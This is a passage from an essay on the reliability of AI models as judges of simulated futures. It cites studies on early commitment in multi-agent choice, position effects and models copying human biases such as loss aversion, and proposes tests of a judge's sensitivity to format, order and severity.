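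*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) provides less direct evidence about AI judges. In its experiments, language-model agents repeatedly chose which of two other agents should do a task. They usually settled on one agent within the first few of 50 rounds, and it was often the worse one. An AI judge that could choose which future to run next might give up on one just as early, so running each future a fixed number of times seems as sensible for AI judges as for people.

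A storm's position in the series might also matter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B during a repeated game. The opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to recover from that state, and the middle moves were the hardest. This is only weak evidence that position matters, because information that researchers find hard to recover could still influence the model's choice.

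Models may also copy human biases from descriptions of them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion and then offered them gambles. The more loss aversion a summary reported, the more the models showed in their choices, although the research described it as a bias. The researchers told the models to use only the information provided, which probably explains part of the effect. They didn't test the description-experience gap, but a model trained on decades of psychology papers might reproduce it too. If so, replacing human judges with AI would keep an error that developers may have hoped to remove.

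AI judges are easy to test because they can judge the same future thousands of times without remembering it. A developer could state a 5% chance of a storm in one prompt and list 100 runs, exactly five of which have a storm, in another. She could then vary the order of the runs and the damage the storms do. If the verdicts change with the format or the order, or stay the same when the damage becomes a hundred times worse, she shouldn't train on them.
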